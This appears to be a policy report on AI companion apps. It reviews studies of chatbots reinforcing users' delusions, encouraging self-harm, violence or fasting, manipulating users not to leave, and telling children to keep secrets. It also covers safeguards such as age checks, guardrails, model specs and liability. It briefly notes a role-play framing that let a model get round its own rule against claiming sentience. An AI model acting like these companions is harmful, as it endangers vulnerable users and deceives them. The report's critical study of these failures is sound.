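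The replies were inconsistent when users were in danger. When users expressed suicidal thoughts (69 messages), the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. When users wrote about hurting other people (82 messages), the chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. They encouraged it in a third of cases by one count in the paper and in 17% by another. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him.

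Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from 19 people to estimate who influences whom. They labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not, then fitted a model in which every delusional message makes later ones more likely, by an amount that fades:

influence after n turns = β · e^(−λn)

Here β is the initial strength and λ is how fast it fades. Strength is measured in log-odds, where an increase of 0.69 doubles the odds that a message endorses a delusion. The influences of earlier messages add up, so a new delusional message raises these odds further if it arrives before the last one's influence has faded. The last column below gives the formula's result for n = 3.

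| Influence | Initial strength (β) | Turns until it halves | Left after three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.42 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.56 |

The user has a very strong effect on the chatbot, but it is almost gone after three turns. The chatbot's effect on the user is weaker and lasts somewhat longer, though it also halves within a turn. Each side's consistency with itself persists, especially the chatbot's. This fits the fourth step of the loop, where Oskar's own words help to keep him agreeing with Ines once he has agreed with her.

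A model that left out the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the logs clearly worse. This is evidence against the idea that the chatbots merely echoed delusions that would have developed anyway, but it doesn't rule that out. If a user stopped sleeping and became steadily more delusional, both sides' messages would change, and some of that change might appear in the model as the chatbot's influence. Mehta and colleagues accept that their method shows only that one thing helps to predict another. The obvious experiment, in which some people talk to a chatbot that encourages delusions, would be unethical.

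### Do newer models break the loop?

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 stretches of conversation from 18 such users to newer models and scored the replies. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be conscious, in 15.6% of cases, compared with 86.2% in the original logs.

About half of that improvement probably comes from how the researchers chose these stretches. They picked them because the original replies were bad, so almost any second attempt would look better. When they ran GPT-4o again, it scored only 50.3%. GPT-5.4's 15.6% is still much lower, but some other models did far worse than GPT-5.4, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 64.1%. Newer and larger models were not reliably better.

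When the researchers gave the model 350 earlier messages from the conversation, it failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time after a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0% without them. This is some of the best evidence for the fourth step, because the researchers controlled how much of the conversation the model read. However, only stretches from late in a long conversation had 350 earlier messages to add, and those stretches may have been harder to respond to well even without the added history.

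Role-play gave a Qwen model a way around its own rules. When a user raised the subject of AI sentience, the model's reasoning was that it shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but that within the story the user's love made it alive. A novelist would want this distinction, but someone who already believes the chatbot is alive may not notice it.

The test replays old conversations, so it can't show whether a model would have calmed the user fifty messages earlier. It also leaves out the memory and standing instructions of a real app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that researchers almost never test the apps people use to talk to chatbots.

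### Eating disorders, self-harm and withdrawal

Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested the apps themselves. They created nine simulated users: one man and one woman for each of depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and an eating disorder, plus one man from the incel subculture, whose members often blame women for their lack of a partner. A clinical psychologist chose the users' descriptions. A language model wrote the users' messages, and a second check sent back any that were out of character.

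Each simulated user had a paid Replika account with a boyfriend or girlfriend companion. They first exchanged small talk, then acted out scenarios of up to 15 turns. Of the 25 scenarios, 20 were tied to a condition and five were shared by all users. Another model, GPT-5, rated 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies harmful.

| Scenario | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Eating disorder: making up for having eaten | 62.5% |
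| Eating disorder: pledging to restrict food | 56.2% |
| PTSD: using alcohol or drugs to cope | 56.2% |
| Any user: risky sexual role-play | 48.6% |
| Depression: withdrawing from other people | 46.9% |
| Incel: violent fantasy | 31.2% |
| Depression: passive thoughts of suicide | 6.2% |
| Depression: active thoughts of suicide | 0% |
| Anxiety: all four scenarios | 0% |

Replika did best when the danger was explicit, giving no harmful replies to users with active suicidal thoughts. But it supported users whose wishes sounded like discipline or devotion. When a user felt guilty about eating and planned to go without food, Replika praised her for taking responsibility and promised to help her stick to the plan. It told a withdrawn user, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." A filter that searches for talk of suicide would miss both conversations.

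Almost 91% of Replika's replies supported or mirrored the user, and only 1.4% refused something or set a boundary. This is usually harmless, but when users said they intended to do something risky, 65.8% of the replies were harmful.

The researchers repeated the test on Character.AI with the same users and scenarios, and GPT-5 rated 35.7% of 1,586 exchanges harmful. Many of the harmful replies were again supportive. The rate is more than twice Replika's, but it is a poor basis for ranking the two apps because Character.AI has millions of characters, and testing others could have given a very different result.

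All these rates are approximate. GPT-5 agreed with human judgement on 86.8% of a sample of Replika exchanges, so its error rate was almost as high as the rate of harm it found. Most of the condition-specific rates come from just two conversations, and the incel ones from one. The simulated users kept returning to the dangerous topic, as the scenario required, so the audit is a stress test, not an estimate of what happens in ordinary use. It mainly tests the second step of the loop, because the simulated users didn't edit, regenerate or rate any replies. Real users who do might make the companion even more agreeable.

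### Who starts it?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, collected 35,390 excerpts from conversations with Replika that 10,149 users had posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. About 29% contained harmful behaviour by the companion, which the researchers sorted into six categories:

- harassment and violence (34.3% of the harmful cases)
- relational transgressions, such as manipulation, neglect or infidelity (25.9%)
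- misinformation (18.7%)
- verbal abuse and hate (9.4%)
- encouragement of substance abuse or self-harm (7.4%)
- privacy violations, including claims to be spying on the user (4.1%)

The taxonomy's definition of harm is broad. Replika's claim that the French Open is a golf tournament counts as misinformation, alongside conspiracy theories about vaccines. The taxonomy's distinction between companions that start something harmful and those that go along with it is more useful.

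| | The companion takes part | The companion encourages it or lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| **The companion starts it** | Perpetrator: insults the user without provocation | Instigator: brings up drug use and makes it sound attractive |
| **The user starts it** | Facilitator: offers to help a user who wants to drink too much | Enabler: tells a user who plans to die the next day to "do it mindfully" |

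The loop explains only the harms in the bottom row. A companion acting as a perpetrator isn't following its user, and many of the most notorious complaints about Replika, including sexual advances that continued after users said "stop", belong in the top row. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many cases fall into each role, so their study can't show how much of the harm comes from companions agreeing with their users.

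In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) extracted the text of more than 30,000 Reddit screenshots of companion conversations and used software to find the first extreme message about self-harm, sex, violence or harassment. They conclude that it overwhelmingly came from the user.

Their counts support this much better for some subjects than for others. In the first turn of a screenshot, self-harm content came from users 48 times and from companions 14 times. Sexual content came from users 674 times and from companions 383 times, but the counts for violence were nearly even, at 662 for users and 623 for companions. A screenshot also begins wherever the user cropped it, so the companion may have raised the subject earlier.

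Companions played along with roughly 60–70% of users' extreme sexual and violent messages and about 45% of harassing ones, and rarely refused. The more joy or sadness a user expressed, the more the companion expressed in return, though the effect was about twice as strong for joy. Companions were generally more cheerful than their users, which may be some protection against shared despair.

Companions were less willing to go along with self-harm, but they often gave no coherent answer. When one user wrote that nobody would miss them and that they would try to end their life that night, the companion replied, "Goodbye".

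In long conversations, it can be impossible to separate the user's steering from the product's. One of the 19 people in the delusion logs asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards. The user pasted the chatbot's message into new conversations and kept revising it, much as other users revise a character definition. The chatbot then said the message had produced "emergent behavior". The user chose to carry the personality from chat to chat, but the chatbot wrote the original text and falsely explained why it worked.

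Another participant began by using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe it was a conscious version of one of the characters. This kind of case is perhaps the hardest for a platform to handle, because the user's early conversations contained nothing to correct.

In other cases, the product clearly led the user, applying pressure the user had not asked for. When one user asked Replika whether to leave work early, it said yes, "because you want to spend more time with me". When another couldn't afford to buy it a virtual necklace, it still asked for one.

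### Which kinds of reliance go with distress?

The loop requires a user who keeps coming back, and most people who do are fine. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which kinds of reliance deserve concern. They define overreliance as emotional reliance that becomes compulsive, excludes other people or reduces a person's independence. They used earlier research to list 14 behaviours that might be signs of it, then looked for them in conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They left out conversations that were purely role-play.

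At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but observable harm linked to the companion appeared in only 12 of them (10.5%). The table covers the five most common behaviours. The last column shows the share of each behaviour's occurrences that coincided with a harm.

| What the user does | Times seen | Times seen with a harm | Per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the companion as a genuine companion | 457 | 27 | 6 |
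| Shares private life | 608 | 26 | 4 |
| Trusts its personal advice | 201 | 21 | 10 |
| Depends on it for comfort | 178 | 25 | 14 |
| Lets it judge their feelings and relationships | 87 | 20 | 23 |

Treating the AI as a real companion overlaps with harm most often in total, mainly because so many people do it. Letting the AI decide whether one's feelings are justified is much rarer but has a far higher rate of overlap with harm. Some of this overlap is circular, since "dependency" is itself one of the harms. With dependency excluded, letting the AI judge one's feelings still has the highest rate, at 16 per 100.

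A plausible reason is that a user who asks "Am I overthinking this?" wants a second opinion, but a companion that follows its user may repeat the user's own. With only 12 people, though, one or two unusual users could account for the whole pattern. Unhappiness may also lead people to ask for more judgements.

The study also describes a good deal of distress that had nothing to do with too much agreement, including three cases in which a companion that disagreed more would not have helped. One man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it asked for his name. One woman was frustrated that her companion kept blaming her for her problems with her boyfriend. Another received sensible advice to see a therapist and replied that she couldn't afford one.

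### What can a death show about cause?

Nguyen and colleagues describe a lawsuit that Megan Garcia filed against Character.AI's developer after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleges that he became deeply attached to one of the platform's characters, experienced it as a romantic partner and withdrew from his offline activities before his death.

Other deaths followed conversations with different kinds of products. Moore and colleagues mention the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT, and report that one person whose chat logs they studied died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. This person loved the chatbot, believed that AI was sentient and thought they had to kill OpenAI's employees to stop a genocide. Zhang and colleagues cite a man who died in 2023 after a chatbot on the app Chai encouraged him to take his own life.

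Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI alleges that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves, and complete transcripts could show whether they did. But transcripts alone could not establish why Sewell died, because that depends on what would have happened if he had never used the app. His withdrawal from other activities could have been a result of his attachment to the character or a reason for it.

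Individual cases can still be evidence about cause. A companion may have contributed to a death even if the person was already ill. The evidence that it contributed is stronger if the person was well before they began using it, if it raised the idea of suicide first, if it discouraged them from getting help, or if the person repeated its reasons to other people. The evidence is weaker if the companion kept urging the person to talk to someone and the person kept changing the subject. Investigators need the whole history to tell these cases apart, including what the person told family and friends.

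Even a complete chat history can mislead readers about who steered the conversation, because an ordinary transcript may show only the final version of a reply that the user regenerated or rewrote. A terrible sentence could be the model's first answer to an innocent question, its sixth attempt, or the user's own words. The company may be able to tell which if it has kept the discarded versions and the character definition. If a child regenerated a reply six times to get encouragement to self-harm, that would show how the child steered the companion, but also that the product eventually provided the encouragement.

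Cases and logs also can't show how often companions contribute to serious harm. The people in the delusion logs took part because a chatbot had harmed them. Reddit users post screenshots that are shocking or funny, and Chu and colleagues found that humour was the most common theme in the comments on harmful screenshots. The 110 people who donated ordinary conversations are a fairer sample, but a small one, and people in the middle of a crisis are unlikely to volunteer.

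Companies could estimate the real rate more accurately because they hold all their users' conversations, but they would still need people to check the messages that software flags. In the delusion logs, software flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, and the researchers who read them confirmed only 82.

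## Which safeguards can platforms apply, and how well do they work?

A platform can intervene at every stage of steering, from the moment someone writes a character to the moment another person rates its replies. To see what each safeguard would catch, imagine that a user has published this character:

> Marek, 27, is your boyfriend and personal trainer. He is strict, jealous and devoted. He pushes you hard because he loves you, he hates sharing you with other people, and he never breaks character.

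Two people start talking to the same AI companion. Dana is 34 and enjoys dark romances. Leah is 15, has an eating disorder and gave a false date of birth when she signed up. The companion's character definition could entertain Dana but make Leah seriously ill.

### Limits that no setting can override

A few rules should hold whatever a character definition contains. A company can train its model to follow them, repeat them in standing instructions that users can't edit, or enforce them with separate code.

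OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, gives an unusually detailed account of where it draws this line. The version of October 29, 2026 rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the change because more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their own apps within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

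| Kind of rule | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| Root-level rules | Only OpenAI, by revising the Spec |
| A developer's instructions for an app | The developer, within the root-level rules |
| User-level principles | The user, by explicitly asking |
| Guidelines | The user, even without asking outright |

The new version puts more emphasis on using root-level rules to stop models from exposing private information or breaking the law. A chatbot that gave out a stalking victim's address, as James Florence's did, would presumably violate such a rule no matter how its creator had set it up.

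Marek's strictness and jealousy look more like matters of style. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI has dropped most of its detailed style rules so that style can follow users' preferences. Mowshowitz objects that the deleted passages included kindness and love of humanity, which are not mere style. His objection has some force for companions, since a partner's kindness matters much more than his use of emoji.

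The Spec also has new guidance on memory. A model should use what it knows about a user but not overgeneralise from it or let it override the details of a request. If Leah has asked Marek to be strict about running, for example, he shouldn't take that as permission to be strict about food.

All of this describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The company admits that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as Cornelißen notes. OpenAI's alignment blog reports a test against an earlier version of the spec, in which its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. This average doesn't show how often a model breaks the particular rules that protect companion users.

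Fixed limits work best for content that is unacceptable in any story, such as sexual role-play with a child. Limits this narrow have few drawbacks, whereas in the role-playing tests, broader training against immoral behaviour also made fictional villains less convincing. A narrow limit would not block Marek's definition.

### A shorter menu

A company can offer a few tested settings instead of letting users write anything they like. ChatGPT has seven personalities and four adjustable characteristics with three levels each, which makes 7 × 3⁴ = 567 combinations. A company could test all of them with simulated users in distress, though it could never test every definition users might write. However, the menu restricts ChatGPT's users very little, because they can also write custom instructions.

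Narrowing the range of a setting may not remove its main risk either. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, signs of attachment were strongest at moderately warm settings, so a platform that removed only the warmest ones would keep those that people found hardest to leave. Sycophancy kept rising with warmth, which is a better reason for a cap. A company choosing a range should therefore measure both attachment and sycophancy rather than assume that moderate settings are safe.

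A menu would prevent users from writing Marek, but also Oskar and nearly every other character on a platform like Character.AI. That restriction may be acceptable for a general assistant, but it would remove most of what users come to a character platform for.

### Reviewing characters before publication

Private characters mainly affect their creators, but a published one can reach millions of people, so it makes sense for platforms to check characters when users publish them. Software can compare a character's name, picture and definition with a list of banned subjects and send doubtful cases to a human reviewer.

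Even a crude check of characters' labels and descriptions would have caught many of the sexualised minors that Graphika found. But detection isn't enough if a platform leaves a character online for months after researchers report it.

Having people review every character would be expensive. At one minute each, the 5.8 million Character.AI characters that Kieserman and colleagues collected would take one full-time reviewer about 96,000 hours, or 48 years. A platform could avoid much of this work by reviewing characters only once they become popular. A threshold of 1,000 interactions would probably exempt most characters, but it would also have exempted the copy of Jennifer Ann Crecente.

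A reviewer would probably approve Marek, because possessive characters are common and nothing in his definition mentions food. The creator could also publish a gentler Marek and make him jealous later, unless the platform reviews him again after each edit.

Talking to a character would reveal more than reading its definition. Before strangers can find a new character, a platform could test it in a few conversations with simulated users, including one with an eating disorder. This would have a fair chance of exposing Marek, because he might well praise a simulated user for skipping dinner. It would take much more computing than a keyword search, and the platform would still have to decide whether to ban him, label him or keep him away from minors.

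### Keeping children away from adult characters

Age checks are supposed to protect Leah without restricting Dana. The simplest kind requires users to enter a date of birth. In 2025, Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* reported that testers could easily get around age gates and Character.AI's guardrails for teenagers. The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots under force of law, assessment says* (2025) reports that, in the same assessment, companions engaged in sexual role-play with people of any age.

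An age check that correctly identifies a child does not help much if the service then treats the child badly. ParentsTogether Action (2025), an advocacy group, tested Character.AI with accounts set up as children's and logged 173 instances of emotional manipulation and addiction. Characters claimed to be real humans, complained of feeling abandoned while the child was away, and told children to hide romantic relationships from their parents. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) reports that Meta's internal rules explicitly allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" interactions with children.

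These tests are more than a year old, and Character.AI has since restricted open-ended chat for minors. The results show how the earlier protections failed, but not how well the current ones work.

OpenAI adds safeguards for users who say at sign-up that they are under 18, and for accounts under parental controls. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* lists subjects on which the model should take extra care, including romantic role-play, disordered eating and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. These closely match what could go wrong between Leah and Marek. Leah has claimed to be an adult, but she could still get these protections if a parent has linked her account, or if OpenAI's age prediction estimates that she is under 18. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. It can miss some teenagers, though, and parental controls depend on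 parents knowing that the account exists, which is a weakness because some companions have told children to keep secrets.

It would be more reliable for the phone or computer to check once whether its user is an adult and pass the result to each app. Linthicum and colleagues prefer this to separate checks by every app, but they acknowledge that no trusted third-party system exists to do it at scale. Shared devices, such as a family tablet, would also be a problem. Checks in each app are available now, but for the reliable ones, adults have to give a document or a picture of their face to a company that also stores their private conversations.

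Age is also an imperfect guide to who needs protection. In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), the legal scholar Robert Mahari points out that anyone who is lonely may be vulnerable, and worries that policymakers will rely too heavily on age gates. If Leah were 19 and just as ill, even a perfect age check would let her through.

### Guardrails that read the whole conversation

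Leah differs from Dana in what she tells Marek. A guardrail that checks the conversation can respond to that difference, but one that checks each reply separately may find only a boyfriend saying he is proud of her.

In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test for harms of this kind and then a guardrail to detect them. They began with 13 categories of harm, a more detailed version of the taxonomy that Zhang and colleagues had drawn from Replika conversations. Besides self-harm and hate speech, the categories include control, manipulation, infidelity and disregard for the user's feelings. The researchers used a language model to break these down into 135 specific behaviours, which they checked by hand.

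They then created 100 settings for each category, 1,300 in all, in three steps:

1. **The user.** The researchers combined attributes such as age, mood, money worries and number of close friends into 39,000 candidate users. GPT-4o removed contradictions, such as a married schoolchild, which left 20,725. The researchers sampled 100 for each category, and GPT-4o turned each one into a written description.
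2. **The companion.** GPT-4o wrote a character card to suit that user's background and needs. It gave the companion's name, its relationship with the user, its temperament and its way of speaking.
3. **The scenario.** GPT-4o wrote two sentences. The first explained what had just happened and why the user was turning to the companion. The second described what the user would say or do to test one of the 135 behaviours.

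Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash played the users and pressed each companion towards the harmful behaviour. The model playing the companion was given only the character card and the conversation, so it had no direct information about the test. The researchers ran separate conversations of one, three, five and seven turns, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the companion had shown the behaviour. On a sample of 390 conversations, its judgements agreed very closely with those of people.

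| Model playing the companion | Unsafe after one turn | Unsafe after seven turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 2.7% | 9.9% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.6% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9.0% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9% | 49.8% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 23.2% | 51.1% |
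| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 57.9% |
| Average | 9.8% | 28.1% |

A platform that replaced the least safe model tested with the safest would cut unsafe conversations by about 90%, probably more than any other safeguard here could achieve. It might also lose some of the character acting that its users like, but the test did not measure this.

A seven-turn conversation counts as unsafe if any of its replies is, so the rise from 9.8% to 28.1% doesn't show that the models got worse as they went on. If every reply had carried an independent 9.8% risk, about 51% of the longer conversations would have been unsafe. Companies still shouldn't rely on tests of single replies, because the first reply was safe in 84% of the unsafe seven-turn conversations.

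The rates also depend heavily on which model simulates the user. In a smaller comparison, companions behaved unsafely in 18.7% of conversations when Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user and in 5.1% when GPT-4o mini did. Like the audit of Replika, this is a stress test, so its percentages are weak evidence of how often ordinary chats go wrong.

Some of the failures would not trouble every user. GPT-5.6 Luna was the safest model overall but failed 27% of the infidelity tests, in which a companion might say that it loves someone else. This could hurt a user who sees the companion as a partner, but someone writing a love triangle would want it. The taxonomy also counts role-play that portrays drunkenness approvingly as substance abuse and simulated violence as aggression, so much ordinary fiction would count as unsafe.

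### How well does the guardrail detect harm?

Liao and colleagues used the failed conversations to train CompanionGuard, a fine-tuned version of Meta's small safety model Llama Guard 3. They turned most of these conversations into two training examples, an unsafe one ending with the first harmful reply and a safe one ending with the reply before it. This should teach the guardrail to recognise when a conversation goes wrong. A version trained on whole conversations wrongly flagged 46% of safe examples, compared with 27% for the version they kept.

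CompanionGuard classified 73.5% of 857 test examples correctly. Its published scores imply that it caught about 74% of the harmful replies. The original Llama Guard 3 classified only 49% of the examples correctly. Even when the researchers gave it the 13 categories, it never correctly identified control, manipulation, infidelity or disregard.

Without special training, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 72%, almost as high as CompanionGuard. The correct answers came from Claude Sonnet 5's own earlier judgements, made when it had been told which behaviour to look for. Without that information, it disagreed with those judgements more than a quarter of the time. A guardrail on a real platform would not have that information either.

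The study measured only detection. CompanionGuard did not block or change any replies, so the results don't show how much harm it would prevent or how much ordinary role-play it would disrupt. The false alarms give a rough idea of the disruption. If Dana gets 40 harmless replies from Marek in an evening, a guardrail that wrongly flags 27% of them would interrupt her about 11 times. The true figure might be lower, because the safe examples in the test all came from conversations that were about to go wrong.

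Results on real conversations support this guess, but they also show a bigger problem, which is that CompanionGuard misses many harmful conversations. Its scores on 1,391 companion conversations imply that it wrongly flagged about 8% of the safe ones and caught only about 32% of the harmful ones. On a second collection, of Replika conversations from Reddit, it caught somewhere between 42% and 54% of the harmful ones.

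When harmful replies are rare, false alarms can outnumber the harmful replies a guardrail catches. Suppose one reply in 100 is harmful. At the rates for real conversations, out of 10,000 replies the guardrail would catch 32 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 830 harmless ones. On a service with millions of users, human moderators could not read every flagged reply.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the platform does next. If it has the model write another reply, the user may never notice. If it blocks the chat, it can ruin a scene or stop a reconciliation, as happened twice in the Minion trial. A platform could therefore let a fairly inaccurate guardrail trigger a new reply, but require much stronger evidence before it interrupts someone or calls for help.

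CompanionGuard might well detect Marek telling Leah not to see her friends, since control was the relational harm it detected best. It would probably flag the same line in Dana's chat too, because it has no information that she chose him for this behavior. It is harder to predict whether it would flag praise for skipping a meal, since the praise sounds supportive and the taxonomy has no category for eating disorders.

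The guardrail would also miss context from earlier in a long relationship. Liao and colleagues trained it on texts of at most 8,192 tokens, roughly 6,000 English words, which a devoted user can write in a weekend. If Leah mentioned her illness in March, a guardrail checking her chat in May would need a stored note about it, and that note would be very sensitive information.

### Helping users correct a companion

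A guardrail can only enforce the platform's definition of harm. Dana may enjoy Marek's jealousy but dislike his remarks about her weight, in which case she has to correct him herself. Fan and colleagues recommend three kinds of help for users in her position.

**Guided tools** would show users that they can correct a companion and how to do it step by step. The help should fit how users think of the companion, since explaining training data could spoil the experience for someone who regards it as a baby. **Community sharing** would give users a forum where they could compare strategies and upvote the best ones. **A channel to experts** would let developers suggest strategies and let users report problems through structured forms, which developers could use to improve the model.

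Fan and colleagues did not test any of these proposals. The closest thing to a test of guided tools is a study of Minion, whose users settled most of their arguments with companions, but the study had no comparison group. A better trial would randomly assign people to get guidance or not, then check a month later whether the companion had gone back to its old behaviour, how much time the corrections had taken and how much distress they had caused.

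Users would probably upvote strategies that produce a quick apology, because they can see one straight away. A forum could correct for this by asking people to report again after a week. It would also have to deal with people who share ways to make characters crueller, much as Luda's users shared advice on degrading her.

The reports to developers seem the most valuable part, provided someone at the company reads them. If a thousand people report that characters mock their weight, the company can fix the model once instead of leaving each user to argue with it.

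Fan and colleagues want platforms to show users how to repair a relationship so that they don't abandon the app. This advice deserves some suspicion because it suits the company's interests, and Fan and colleagues also say that leaving is sometimes the better choice. A guide for Leah should explain how to delete Marek as clearly as it explains how to improve him.

### Keeping one user's changes away from others

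Suppose many of Marek's fans give a thumbs up to his most jealous replies. If the company trains its shared model on those ratings, other characters, including Oskar, could become more possessive too.

The surest protection is not to train the shared model on users' ratings of companion replies. But the company would lose useful complaints, such as low ratings for bigoted replies. A sensible compromise is to use ratings to find faults and have trained staff write examples that correct them, though this is slower and more expensive than training on the ratings directly.

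A company that does train on ratings can filter them first. Filters had mixed results in Williams and colleagues' simulations and sometimes only changed how the model deceived people. A limit on ratings per account helps against deliberate attackers only if accounts are hard to create in bulk. With a limit of five, an attacker would need only 20 accounts to submit the 100 malicious ratings in Hillel and colleagues' smallest attack.

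None of this would remove the ratings from Marek's fans or Leah's thumbs up for a reply that praised her fasting, because those ratings are sincere. To exclude Leah's, the company would have to judge the reply itself and ignore how much she liked it.

### Making companions easier to leave

Some features, such as guilt-inducing replies to a goodbye or unprompted messages, encourage people to keep using a companion whatever character they have chosen. Platforms can limit these features without judging anyone's story. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services advises lawmakers to target design features instead of content.

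A rule about how companions respond to goodbyes would be fairly easy to test. The platform could repeat the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, in which simulated users said they were leaving, and count the manipulative replies before and after introducing the rule. This would show whether the companion had stopped pressuring users to stay, but not whether users had become less dependent on it. To find that out, the platform would have to follow real users, and it should measure how much time they spend with other people as well as in the app.

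Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) go much further in *Tool or Companion?*. They argue that warmth and personality lead people to treat chatbots as social beings, and that chatbots should primarily be tools that support human relationships. Kirk and colleagues' trial supports their concern about attachment but found no measurable harm to wellbeing, which is a reason to be cautious about removing something many people value. A company that sells AI companions could also hardly follow this advice without giving up its product.

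Reminders that the companion is a machine are cheaper but probably less effective. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out that people may respond to a chatbot as if it had a human-like mind even when they know what it is. The women who had programmed their own companions' wake-up timers are an example. A reminder might still help someone who is unsure, such as a child whose companion has claimed to be human.

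A goodbye rule would override the part of Marek's definition that makes him sulk when Leah leaves. When she says she is meeting a friend, he would wish her a good evening. But she might stay anyway, because he is the only one who admires her for not eating. Dana's jealous boyfriend would seem out of character, because he would stay relaxed when a jealous man would object. The platform should tell users before introducing the rule, since sudden changes to companions have distressed people even when made for safety.

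### How far should platforms protect adults from their own choices?

Academics, civil society groups and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI took part in the workshop behind Linthicum and colleagues' report. Participants broadly favoured companions that help people practise for human relationships rather than replace those relationships. The report does not resolve their disagreements about how far companies should restrict erotic role-play for adults, how much emotional intimacy a companion should encourage, and when protecting an adult becomes paternalism.

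The case for letting Dana choose is strong. She is an adult, she knows that Marek is fictional, and no other person is involved. Prohibitions also often fail to change what people want. Public Citizen cites an analysis of a million ChatGPT conversation logs in which sexual content was the second most common use, although OpenAI's rules prohibited erotic content at the time. If a mainstream platform bans Marek, Dana may move to one with no guardrails.

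OpenAI gives another reason for restraint in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, written before the October revision. The company argues that if it trained a model to obey only the instructions it considers good for society, it would become a judge of morality on a very broad scale. The new Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". It asks the model to consider what users might think after reflection and to raise points they may have missed, but not to treat its prediction as their decision. So if Dana wanted to cancel a holiday with her sister because Marek was jealous, the model could ask whether she would regret it but would leave the choice to her.

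The case for more protection is that the choice to use a companion is sometimes less free than it seems. A lonely person may choose one freely and be unable to give it up months later. The company also has a much stronger financial interest in that choice than a novelist's publisher does, because its product can adapt to each customer and ask them to stay. Erotic role-play and emotional intimacy raise different concerns. Someone can enjoy an explicit story and forget about it, while a non-sexual companion that tells them every night that nobody else understands them could do much more damage. A platform that bans sexual content but permits that kind of intimacy may be restricting the wrong thing.

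The Virginia report suggests that platforms could reduce the conflict by setting strict limits on extreme harms for everyone and adding protective defaults that users can change. A platform could hide possessive characters by default and let adults turn them on. Dana could do this in a few seconds, but so could Leah if the platform believed she was an adult.

To treat Leah and Dana differently, the platform would have to act on what they say. Once Leah mentions that she hasn't eaten since yesterday, Marek could step out of his role, tell her plainly that this is dangerous and encourage her to talk to someone she trusts, while Dana's story continues as before. This would protect Leah without banning Marek, but the platform would also have to check everything Dana writes. She may accept that more readily if software does the checking and keeps no record than if a human reviewer might read her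 conversations.

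## Who is responsible for a companion that its user has shaped?

Suppose Marek does harm Leah. A stranger wrote and published him, and the platform runs him on a model licensed from another company. One evening Leah tells Marek that she hasn't eaten for two days, and he tells her to have some soup. She regenerates the reply five times, until he says he is proud of her. She keeps that version, and a week later she is in hospital.

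Leah, the author, the platform and the model's developer all contributed to the reply she kept, and there is a case for holding each responsible.

Marek's first answer was sensible, but Leah worked to get a worse one and chose it. If Dana, an adult, had done this, many people would say she bore some responsibility for acting on the answer she pressed for. But Leah is 15, her illness is the reason she kept pressing, and the platform gave her the button to do it.

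The author wrote a jealous trainer who never breaks character, which made praise for fasting more likely. But he never mentioned food and could not have known that Leah was talking to Marek. An author who writes a starvation "coach" intends the harm and deserves far more blame. Suing authors would rarely help anyone, though, since many are anonymous and few could pay.

The platform put Marek in front of strangers, earned money from him and could check the whole conversation. It was the only one of the four with both the information and the power to step in that evening, so its share of the responsibility is probably the largest. The main argument against heavy liability is its effect on other users. A platform that had to pay for every bad outcome would probably ban Marek altogether, so Dana would lose him too.

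The developer trained the model that produced a reply praising fasting on the sixth attempt, and the developer could correct this for every app at once. But it may never have seen Marek's definition or Leah's chat. It is more responsible if its own tests showed that users can get such replies by regenerating, or if it sold the model as safe for companions. Character.AI has its own models, so it is both the platform and the developer.

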